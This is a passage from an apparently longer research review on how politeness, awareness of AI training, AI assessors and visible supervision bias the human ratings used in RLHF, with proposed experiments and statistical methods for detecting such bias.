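These motives affect ratings differently. Someone who says "please" to get a better answer has no obvious reason to overrate it afterwards, but someone who believes in an AI uprising does if he thinks the AI will remember. People who are polite out of habit may or may not overrate answers, since they can say "please" without thinking and still press thumbs-down. Some respondents probably also exaggerate how polite they are, because people approve of politeness.

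Records of actual conversations avoid that problem. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) analyzed 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with politeness markers fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. Šekrst and Karlić think some of the remaining politeness is habit carried over from conversations with people. But they consider one prompt in ten too many to be incidental, and suggest that a stable minority of users is polite as a precaution about future AI.

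The decline fits the idea that courtesy fades as a technology becomes familiar, but it has other possible causes. Many new people started using ChatGPT between those years, and Šekrst and Karlić cannot tell whether individual users became less polite. Prompts also became more fragmentary over the same period, and a user who types "to English" instead of writing a full request leaves out "please" as well as the verb. Shared conversations may also be unusual, since people choose which ones to make public.

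People's use of polite words also changes over the course of a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that "thank you" typically came in the user's last message. "Please" was rare at first, then rose steeply and fell again, whereas people talking to each other usually put it in their first request. The suggested explanation is that users begin as if they were typing into a search engine and gradually start treating the chatbot as they would a person. If so, courtesy should affect ratings more at the end of a long conversation than after the first answer, which developers could check. A closing "thank you" resembles the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot leave as a goodbye.

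### How large the effect could be

For older machines, having the machine itself ask for its rating probably has an average effect between zero and about d = 0.3. That is the upper end of Heyselaar's interval, and her experiment is both the largest and the most faithful replication. The other experiments have wider intervals that allow for larger effects, but some of their estimates are positive and others negative. A general effect above d = 1 is no longer believable.

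At d = 0.3, a person who gives their rating to the machine itself would rate it higher than someone who rates it elsewhere 58% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. On the Munich likability scale, that is a shift of about 0.2 points out of 5. A small average effect could also come from a few very polite people. If one user in ten raised their ratings by a standard deviation and the rest were candid, the average effect would be only 0.1 standard deviations.

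The same range is a reasonable first guess for chatbots, though the effect could be larger because they converse much better than the earlier machines. In RLHF, courtesy distorts comparisons only when people are kinder to some answers than to others. The experiments above could not detect this because participants in each one rated essentially the same machine behavior.

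## How people act when an AI is learning from them or judging them

In the politeness experiments, the computers did not learn from people's ratings, and nobody used the ratings to judge the people who gave them. But feedback to a chatbot may train the next version, and many job applicants now know that a program will score their answers. People who believe that an AI is learning from them or judging them have a reason to answer differently, even if they feel no courtesy toward it.

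### Turning down money to train an AI

The best-known experiments on training an AI use the ultimatum game, a standard way to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

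Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people play 24 online rounds in which they accepted or rejected a proposed split of $10. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. An icon showed whether each offer came from a person or an AI. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a second session within a few weeks. They told the other 103 about a second session but not about any training.

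Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than other players and accepted fair ones about as often. The test statistics imply an effect of about d = 0.36 on unfair offers, slightly above the likely range for politeness toward older machines. Players treated offers from people and from the AI the same way.

They may have been thinking of their own earnings. The second session paid three times as much, so it would have been worth giving up a little money to teach the AI to make fair offers. To check this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 335 people, in which one group trained an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected more unfair offers than the controls (d of about 0.7), as did a group that expected to meet its own AI (about 0.6). The two training groups did not reliably differ. Both also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently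 because they turned down more offers of $4, which is less than an even split.

Rejecting unfair offers cost players very little in both experiments. The researchers paid players 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If all six amounts appeared equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer lost 5 cents on average. As Treiman and colleagues acknowledge, people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink if rejecting them cost more. This matters less for feedback to chatbots, because a dishonest thumbs-up costs nothing.

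*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five more experiments by the same researchers. People who thought they were training an AI again rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit. When the researchers invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time, those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit.

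In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some players that their choices would teach an AI how to respond to proposals, rather than make them, in a later session. Some players would make those proposals themselves, so accepting a low offer would get them money now and teach the AI to accept low offers, which would let them keep more money later. People rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers infer that they were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

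But deliberate behavior need not be selfish. Someone can think carefully and decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal, particularly if it will be answering other people's proposals. The 2025 experiments therefore count against the idea that people teach the AI for profit, but they don't show whether participants were thinking about the AI at all. Kool raised a similar doubt about the 2024 experiments. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool thought the situation might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

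### Teaching, feeling watched and wanting to be fair

Unlike the controls, the training groups in the 2023 experiments also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" before each offer. A webcam icon then stayed in the corner while the offer was on the screen. The picture was only meant as a reminder, but a webcam is also a common symbol of being watched.

The players may have rejected $2 to teach the AI not to offer it. They may instead have felt watched and wanted to look fair to whoever was behind the camera. Or the mention of training may have made them want to see themselves as fair, because people who set an example for a machine have more reason to notice what kind of example they set. This third motive would be self-presentation to oneself, and it could be present even if nobody watched and the AI learned nothing.

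The persistence found in 2024 doesn't fit teaching very well, because there is no point in teaching an AI that has stopped learning. Self-image fits better, since someone who proudly turned down $2 in the first session might feel like a hypocrite for accepting it in the second. But habit would produce the same behavior, and any of the three motives could lead to a habit, so we can learn little from the second session about why people changed in the first.

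In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose whether to let an AI learn from their choices and whether to read about how it would use those choices with future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, a detailed text had about the same effect as a brief one.

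If merely knowing that an AI was recording them made people feel watched and act more fairly, those who agreed without reading should have changed too. That they didn't supports the teaching explanation, since knowing how the AI will use what it learns helps people teach it. However, participants chose whether to read, and those who chose to read about how an AI would treat strangers may be people who reject unfair offers anyway. The text could also work through self-image, by reminding readers that their choices affect others.

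So none of these experiments fully separates the three explanations. An experiment could do so by varying learning and watching independently and showing everyone the same screen without a webcam, because each explanation would then predict a different pattern. The researchers would tell a random half of the players that someone will go through their choices one by one, and the other half that no person will ever see their individual choices. Within each half, they would tell some players nothing about AI, and tell the rest that an AI trains only on rounds marked on the screen.

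| Why people reject more unfair offers | Where the extra rejections should appear |
|---|---|
| To teach the AI | Only in rounds that train it, whether or not a person will read the choices |
| Because they feel watched | Wherever a person will read the choices, whether or not the round trains the AI |
| To see themselves as fair | In every round once they know about the training, even rounds that nobody reads and no AI learns from |

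Habit could distort this comparison, because a player who rejects $2 in a training round may do so in the next round without thinking. Some players should therefore start with a run of rounds that the AI ignores. The researchers would also have to ask afterwards whether people believed the promise of privacy. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.36 requires about 120 people on each side of a comparison, so the experiment would be affordable. It would probably find a mixture of motives and could estimate how much each contributes.

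The 2026 result also affects how far the earlier results apply to chatbots. The players in 2023 saw a reminder in every round, whereas most people who press a thumbs-up have presumably never read what the company does with it. Paid annotators know what their judgments are for, so they are more like the participants who read the information. If that comparison holds, teaching should affect annotators' comparisons more than ordinary users' reactions, although users who take an interest in training may behave like annotators.

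### Steering a music player

Recommendation algorithms provide a cleaner test of teaching. They choose songs or videos by learning from a user's past behavior, and their designers usually assume, as in RLHF, that feedback depends only on what the person is judging. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by building a music player and recruiting 750 people to use it. The researchers controlled which songs came up, so people's beliefs about the algorithm could differ while the algorithm stayed the same.

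After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it learned mainly from how long they listened.

That figure counts how often people pressed the buttons. It shows that beliefs about the algorithm change whether people give feedback, but not that the feedback becomes less accurate, since an honest listener also has more reason to press a button they believe has an effect. That effect on participation alone would be important for chatbots, because so few users rate answers that a note next to the thumbs saying that the system learns from ratings could change who is in the data.

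The researchers also varied what participants would get in return. Half expected personalized recommendations at the end of the study. The other half expected none, but knew that the researchers would use their behavior to learn about people's taste in music. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure. Only the first group had something to gain from teaching the algorithm. Feeling watched or wanting to please the researchers can't easily explain the difference, because both groups knew that the player was recording them.

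In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored songs they liked so that the platform would not recommend too many similar ones. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Ignoring a song one enjoys clearly departs from honest reporting, because the algorithm is likely to treat the silence as a lack of interest. These are self-reports, however, and the experiment did not measure how often participants hid what they liked.

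Music listeners have a motive to teach an algorithm because it will later serve them. The same motive should apply to a chatbot that adapts to each user. It should be weaker for a chatbot whose maker pools millions of people's reactions, since one thumbs-up then changes almost nothing. But it may not disappear, because people in the ultimatum game also rejected unfair offers when only strangers would encounter the AI.

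### Looking good to an AI assessor

A job applicant taking an automated assessment wants a good score and is not trying to teach the program anything. If she describes herself differently to a program than to a person, the obvious explanation is self-presentation.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 people. Participants generally described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI assessor averaged 6.00 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a human (d = 0.44). In a sample recruited to represent the US population, the effect was smaller (d = 0.30) and stronger among younger people.

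In another study, people who described themselves without any mention of assessment averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both audiences, but more than twice as much for the AI. The first group's answers weren't quite private opinions, since these people were still answering a researcher's questionnaire.

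Some participants in this study answered twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI assessor and once for a human one. Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6. The figure is hypothetical because the researchers chose the cutoff, though other cutoffs gave similar patterns. People's scores also vary between sittings with the same assessor, so some of the 27% would have crossed the cutoff anyway.

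The effect also appeared when something real was at stake. To qualify for a research pool, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 if they are evenly mixed with the intuitive ones, and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median sum was 18 for people who expected a human to assess them and 16 for people who expected an algorithm, a modest difference equivalent to moving two analytical attributes up one place each.

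The best evidence for self-presentation comes from experiments that changed what people believed about the assessor. In one, 2,321 people did the same ranking task, and the researchers asked some of them to write down why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. Higher scores meant that people presented themselves as more intuitive. The median was 18 for those who expected an algorithm to assess them, and 20 both for those who expected a human and for those who had reconsidered their beliefs about the algorithm. In another experiment, some participants had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They scored 21, slightly higher than the people who expected a human, who scored 20.

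People seem to have guessed what the assessor wanted and presented themselves to match, then changed how they presented themselves when their guess changed. Politeness can't explain this pattern, because claiming to be logical doesn't benefit the algorithm. Teaching can't explain it either, because the participants had no reason to think the algorithm was learning from them. The last experiment probably exaggerates how easily this happens, because its instructions came close to telling people which attributes to emphasize.

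Even so, someone who rates a chatbot, unlike an applicant, is doing the assessing and gains little by seeming analytical to it. Beliefs about what an AI values could still affect the feedback. A user who thinks of chatbots as purely logical might complain about a factual error and not mention that the answer was hurtful. Nobody appears to have tested this. The closest parallel to the applicant is an annotator whose employer uses an AI program to check the ratings. He is being assessed too, so he may pick the answer he expects the program to pick.

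Job applicants also perform for AI interviewers. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) found that 18 Reddit users and 5 people interviewed for the study described exaggerating their energy or expressions because they assumed the system was tracking them. Some forced themselves to smile, whereas Fridlund's students apparently didn't plan their smiles. People who post about AI interviews are probably not typical applicants, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common this is.

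Using an AI in hiring does not necessarily make the results worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned 53,660 applications to an AI or a human interviewer. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. However, human recruiters still evaluated the applicants, which may have limited how much applicants changed their behavior for the AI. When Goergen and colleagues told participants that an AI would handle the early stages but a human would make the final decision, the participants' self-descriptions fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

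### Writing captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested how an AI judge affects online piecework, the kind of work paid annotators do. The researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. About half knew that a graduate student would judge their captions, and the rest knew that ChatGPT would.

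The people writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than those writing for a human (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and took less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20.1%, compared with 10.4%), which the researchers treat as a sign of outside help, often from a chatbot.

The evidence that people wrote worse captions for ChatGPT is weaker than the evidence for the differences in length and pasting. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower grades than those written for a human (6.05 compared with 6.32 out of 9), but human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT (5.07 compared with 4.97). Almog and colleagues report that, among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader favored those written for a human. But the choice of judge also changed how long the captions were, so comparing captions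 of equal length removes part of the effect being measured.

The researchers suspect that people kept their captions short for human judges because they expected humans to prefer concise writing. If so, the caption writers were wrong, since an extra 100 characters went with about one more point from the human graders and only half a point from ChatGPT. Goergen and colleagues similarly note that applicants may be wrong to assume that an AI gives most weight to analytical ability. A learner therefore can't work out how an audience has changed people's answers from the audience's actual preferences alone.

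Another possible reason for the difference is that people cared less about impressing ChatGPT. Asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. If so, the judge changed how much people wanted to look good, rather than the way they wanted to look good. This would matter for annotation too, because an annotator who expects only a program to see his work may not flatter anyone but may also read less carefully.

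Almog and colleagues also asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and only 13 of the 208 said yes. The researchers then offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written, and 29 said it would. Some of the 29 may not have used AI and simply expected the software to be wrong. Yet of the 26 people who had pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, half still said no.

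## How to measure self-presentation in a set of ratings

Annotators are unlikely to be more candid about trying to impress somebody than the caption writers were about using AI, so researchers need methods that don't rely on annotators admitting it. They can change who annotators think will see their ratings and check whether the ratings change. They can also use methods that survey researchers developed for questions about bribes, drugs and prejudice.

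### Changing who sees the ratings

A company that pays annotators to give chatbot answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and suspects that they are trying to please their supervisors, should first work out whether they have any reason to. According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), a sensitive survey question distorts someone's answer only if four conditions hold. The person must have an audience in mind (possibly themselves), believe this audience could learn or guess their answer, have an idea of which answer it prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one, for example through embarrassment or lost money. An annotator who could lose his contract may meet all four conditions, while someone who presses thumbs-down at home may meet none.

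The company then has to predict whether the audience will raise or lower the ratings. That depends on what annotators believe supervisors want, and they may disagree about whether supervisors prefer generous ratings or annotators who are hard to please. Blair and colleagues found that people who answered the Afrobarometer, a large survey of African countries, varied widely in who they thought had sponsored it. If half the annotators think supervisors want generosity and half think they want strictness, the two shifts can cancel out and leave the average unchanged, even though every annotator is adjusting their ratings to suit supervisors. The company can avoid this by asking annotators what they think supervisors like a few days before they rate, then analyzing the two groups separately. It should also write down its prediction before collecting any ratings, because it is easy to explain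 a difference in either direction afterwards.

Next, a computer randomly picks half of the annotators to read that their supervisor will see each rating next to their name. The others read that the company will delete all names before anyone looks at the ratings, which must be true. Both groups rate the same answers for the same pay and read the same information about how the ratings will train the AI. If only one group read about the training, the groups' ratings could differ because that group was trying to teach the AI. The webcam picture caused this problem in the ultimatum game experiments.

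Finally, the company compares the share of thumbs-ups in the two groups. Because the notices were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the notice. The difference measures the effect of one change in visibility, which may be smaller than the whole effect of having an audience, because annotators who believe their names will be removed may still imagine somebody reading, as Fridlund's solitary students may have done.

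It helps to ask every annotator at the end who they thought would see their ratings. If only 60% believed the notices and the rest ignored them, a true effect of 5 percentage points would appear as 3.

### Why existing groups are a poor substitute

Companies already have data they could use to compare volunteers with paid annotators, or ratings that other people can see with private ones. The experiment is still needed because these groups differ in much more than their audience.

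Paid annotators rate whatever they are shown, whereas volunteers choose which questions to ask and when to rate. If volunteers give more thumbs-ups, they may be more polite, they may have asked easier questions, or they may have left without rating answers that bored them. Comparing public and private ratings raises a similar problem. Suppose 70% of public ratings are positive but only 55% of private ones. People decide which conversations to make public, and they probably choose the ones that went well, so the public answers may have been better.

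Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of differences the company has recorded, such as age or topic, but not of differences in motive or mood. A company that already plans to make ratings public can do better by first making them public for a random half of its users, which turns the launch into an experiment with little extra work.

### How many ratings the experiment needs

Suppose 50% of private ratings are thumbs-ups and the company wants to detect a rise to 55% when ratings are visible. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting a real effect. The number of ratings needed in each group is then

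n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 reflects the false-alarm risk and 0.84 the power. With 0.50 and 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 ratings per group. The gap is squared, so small effects are expensive. Detecting a rise to 60% takes only about 385 ratings per group, but detecting the 3-point rise that would remain if 40% of annotators ignored the notices takes about 4,350.

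These numbers assume that every rating comes from a different person. But annotators usually give many ratings each, and one person's ratings tend to be similar because some people are generous and others strict. The usual correction multiplies the required number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is how alike one person's ratings are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's ratings) to 1 (identical). If each annotator gives 10 ratings and ρ is 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many ratings, or about 2,960 from 296 people per group. If ρ is 0.3, it needs about 5,770 ratings from 577 people per group.

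People who work together may also resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to annotators who share an employer and working conditions. With clusters of 200 people and a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. They note that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF annotators. The company should therefore randomize individuals rather than whole teams, and estimate ρ in a small pilot before deciding how many people to hire.

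Ordinary users would be much harder to study than paid annotators. Users of the programming assistant Cider Chat rated only 0.6% of turns, and at that rate a company would have to show about 260,000 answers in each group to collect 1,560 ratings. Visibility may also change who rates. Suppose 1,000 private answers receive 6 thumbs-ups and 4 thumbs-downs, while 1,000 visible answers receive 12 and 4. The share of thumbs-ups rises from 60% to 75%, perhaps only because six more satisfied users pressed the button. The company should therefore report how many people rated as well as what they chose.

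An equal rise for every answer cancels out in RLHF's comparisons, so the company also has to test whether visibility raises ratings more for some answers than others (for warm answers, say, than for plain ones). Showing that a 5-point rise for warm answers is absent for plain ones takes about four times as many ratings in total as detecting the rise alone.

### Hiding each answer behind a spinner

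Survey researchers can also remove the second of Blair and colleagues' conditions, people's belief that the audience could learn their answer. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way for people to answer a sensitive question without telling even the interviewer which of two groups they belong to. When annotators compare two answers, the groups can be those who prefer the first and those who prefer the second.

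Each annotator receives a spinner that lands on A with a known probability p, say 75%, and otherwise on B. The annotator spins it where nobody can see, and says "yes" if it lands on the answer they prefer and "no" if it doesn't. The company hears the yes or no but never learns where the spinner landed. If π is the share of annotators who really prefer A, the chance of hearing a yes is

P(yes) = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

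The first part covers people who prefer A and spin A, and the second covers people who prefer B and spin B. Solving for π gives

π = (share of yeses − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose answer A is the warmer of the two, and 55% of annotators choose it when they vote openly. A second random group uses the spinner, and 45% say yes. Then π, the share who seem to prefer A in private, is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 40%, which is 15 percentage points lower than in the open vote. The spinner protects individuals because a yes is weak evidence about any one of them. A supervisor who knew the overall result and heard an annotator say yes would raise his estimate that this person prefers A from 40% to 67%.

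This privacy makes the estimate less precise. Warner calculates that when opinion is evenly divided and p is 75%, about 400 people are needed for a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with about 100 if everyone answers a direct question truthfully. Moving p closer to 50% gives people more privacy but makes the estimate noisier, and at exactly 50% the yeses carry no information.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many people would otherwise answer falsely. In one of Warner's examples, 1,000 people answer, 60% belong to group A, and a tenth of those deny it when asked directly. Warner compares the two methods by mean squared error, which counts both random error and systematic bias. The randomized method's error is 40% as large as the direct question's when p is 70%, but 62% larger when p is 60%.

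The calculation is valid only if people follow the rules, and Warner leaves open whether they will. Annotators have little reason to trust a spinner on their employer's website, since the site could record where it lands. They could instead toss two coins at home and treat two heads as B and anything else as A, which also gives a p of 75%. But someone who is polite to the AI out of habit may still favor the warmer answer, however well the coins protect them.

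### Counting statements in a list

The list experiment also hides individual answers, but participants only have to count. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups. One group reads a list of ordinary statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The other group reads the same list with one sensitive statement added. On average, any difference between the two groups' counts comes from the sensitive statement.

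Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The ordinary list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters and reading about the campaign in the newspaper. Some people got a fifth item about receiving money from a party or politician, and others got one about voting for somebody because of such money. The list and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for somebody because of it. Respondents seem to have been willing to admit taking the money but less willing to admit that it influenced their vote.

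In an invented example, a company wants to know how many people like being flattered by a chatbot. It gives 500 people four harmless statements, such as "I prefer short answers" and "I often ask about food". Another 500 get the same four plus "I like a chatbot to take my side even when I'm wrong". The first group's average count is 2.10 and the second's is 2.45, so an estimated 35% hold the sensitive preference. When the company asks a third group of 500 directly, 20% admit to it, which suggests that 15% of people hold the preference but hide it.

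If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 12 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%. The direct question adds a little more uncertainty, so the margin on the hidden 15 points is about 13 points. That is barely enough for the company to conclude that some people are hiding the preference. If the true gap is 15 points, a repeat of the study would fail to detect it more than a third of the time.

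List experiments are generally imprecise. Blair and colleagues estimate that a list experiment is typically 14 times as variable as a direct question, so it needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the two methods' results only if it exceeds 16 percentage points. Yet across 264 list experiments on sensitive topics, Blair and colleagues found that the biases were typically below 10 points. If a company wants the best estimate of how common a preference is, it may do better to ask directly and accept some bias. According to the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 people is better only when the bias exceeds 5.6 points.

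The size of the bias also depended on the subject. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14.2 points where researchers expected them to overstate it, while questions about prejudice showed almost no bias. This fits the idea that people hide more when a wrong answer could harm them. These figures may not apply to ratings of AI, but they are a reason to look first at annotators whose ratings can affect their jobs.

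A double list experiment can recover some of the lost precision by roughly halving the variance. Everyone answers two lists of different ordinary statements, and the sensitive statement is added to one list for half the people and to the other list for the rest. The ordinary statements should be neither true of everyone nor false of everyone, because a person who reports that all five statements apply reveals that the sensitive one does.

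A list experiment keeps each person's answers private, but somebody who doesn't want to think of himself as liking flattery will still leave that statement out of his count. The method also can't show which ratings are too high. It only estimates how common a preference is, so it is more useful for deciding whether a company has a problem than for correcting its data.

### Pushing people on purpose

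Annotators may also give the ratings they think the researchers want, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. It differs from social desirability bias because what a researcher wants to find may have nothing to do with what people generally approve of. The effect is difficult to eliminate, but researchers can find out how large it could be by deliberately making it worse, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*.

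Researchers told some participants that they expected people shown these instructions to do more of something than normal, such as working or giving money away, and told others that they expected less. If people want to comply, and if these open hints are stronger than any hints already in the study, then the behavior people would show without any pressure lies between the two groups' averages. In stronger versions, the researchers told participants that choosing more, or less, than usual would do the researchers a favor.

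About 19,000 people took part across 11 standard tasks. With the mild hints, the two groups' averages were typically 0.13 standard deviations apart, and in most tasks the difference could have been due to chance. With the request for a favor, the typical gap was 0.6 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in ordinary experiments are probably modest. They also found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who depend on good approval ratings to get jobs, complied no more than members of a less experienced survey panel.

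The same method would work for ratings of chatbots. Suppose annotators rate one chatbot 0.5 standard deviations above another, and each chatbot's average rating is 0.13 standard deviations higher when the researchers mildly hint that they expect high scores than when they hint that they expect low ones. Even if pressure of that size had raised the higher-rated chatbot's scores and lowered the other's, a gap of about 0.37 would remain. If the pressure were as strong as the request for a favor, it could account for the entire gap.

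Evidence on visibility suggests that mild hints may be too weak. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, the mild hints changed giving by 17% and the requests for a favor changed it by 42%. In five earlier studies that varied players' anonymity or whether an outsider was in the room, giving changed by about 21% on average, slightly more than with the mild hints. A company worried about supervisors reading ratings should therefore probably try the stronger wording too.

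Annotators are also supposed to follow some of the requester's wishes, since their instructions tell them what counts as a good answer. The company wants to rule out that they follow wishes it never meant to express. Even then, they may not be managing how they look, because people may follow a hint to be helpful. One way to tell is to combine the hints with the visibility experiment. Annotators who follow a hint only when their names are attached are probably managing how they look, while those who follow it just as much when nobody can trace their ratings more likely think the job requires it.

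Researchers can add this test to the end of an existing study by repeating a few questions with a hint. De Quidt and colleagues found that this gives similar bounds with fewer participants. It also identifies which participants are easiest to influence.

### Ruling out carelessness and missing opinions

Visibility can change ratings without anyone trying to look good, for example because people work harder when someone will check. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies visibility for people who rate AI answers. The closest experiment, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), found this effect on effort among online workers who marked the centers of cells in images. Accuracy was 7.2% lower among workers who knew that nobody would check their work. Self-presentation is unlikely to explain the difference, since marking cells accurately doesn't make anyone look kind or clever.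 The true effect on effort may have been larger, because 4% more people dropped out when their work would go unchecked, and they would probably have been careless if they had stayed.

A company can separate effort from self-presentation by including some answers with definite errors, such as a wrong date or an incorrect sum. When their ratings are visible, annotators who are only paying more attention will catch more of these errors, while those who want to seem generous will shift their ratings even on answers without errors.

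Ratings can also be unreliable because people have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. They report that keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half was also more permissive, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

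The 18.6% figure needs some caution. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote. Keeping the more consistent annotators flipped 17 verdicts and keeping the less consistent ones flipped 11, but the appendix doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. Inconsistency was also measured indirectly, by how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, so the measure could penalize someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from serious ones.

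Whatever the exact figure, this finding isn't evidence of self-presentation, because nobody varied the audience. Filtering out inconsistent annotators might make self-presentation more common in the data, because someone who always condemns a request in order to look responsible would pass the filter.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of each person's choices, the page asking for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. Wu takes this as evidence that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them.

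The swaps happened after people had voted, so they don't show that the votes were wrong. People may also have noticed a swap without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. Nine people described the trick afterwards although they had never objected during the task. They may have realized only later, or they may have kept quiet for social reasons, thinking it rude or risky to tell the people paying them that their website was broken. Wu's experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but a new version could by giving a random half of participants a private button for reporting display errors and a small bonus for using it correctly.

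To find annotators without stable opinions, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of the items adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest asking the same question in different words, since a person whose rating depends on the wording may be making up an opinion on the spot.

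Repeated items can also help identify self-presentation if researchers vary visibility and what the audience seems to want. The table lists what each explanation predicts if supervisors seem to want generous ratings at first and strict ones later.

| Explanation | Same item twice, in private | When supervisors can see the ratings | When supervisors seem to want strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Similar ratings | Ratings rise | Visible ratings fall |
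| Carelessness | Ratings vary | Annotators catch more definite errors | No further change |
| No opinion, no concern about the audience | Ratings vary | Ratings still vary | No change |
| Habitual politeness to the AI | Similar ratings | No change | No change |

Self-presentation to supervisors is the only explanation in the table that predicts that private ratings will stay stable while visible ratings shift, and that the shift will reverse when the supervisors' apparent wishes reverse. This test would miss habitual politeness, which doesn't depend on who is watching. Detecting it requires a comparison like the one in the experiments on politeness to computers.

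Some annotators will fit two rows. A person with no opinion about an answer may rate it at random in private, but give whatever rating the supervisor seems to want when the supervisor can see it. Their visible ratings would then be more consistent than their private ones. Researchers who saw that pattern could conclude that the audience affects the ratings, but they couldn't correct for it by recovering the person's private opinion, because the person doesn't have one.

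## How to collect feedback that depends less on who is watching

If a company finds that its annotators rate differently when supervisors can see them, it can change who asks for a rating, who can see it and when, whether anyone can trace it to the rater, and what the rater earns. Randomized response, where annotators answer using a private spinner, deals only with tracing and makes the results less precise. Nobody appears to have compared the other options for ratings of AI, but online marketplaces have tried several of them on a large scale.

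The easiest thing to change is who asks for the feedback. People may rate a chatbot slightly more kindly when the chatbot itself asks for the rating, and it is easy to move the question to a separate page. Annotators have more to fear from a supervisor who can end their contract, so someone other than that supervisor should collect their ratings.

### Revenge on eBay

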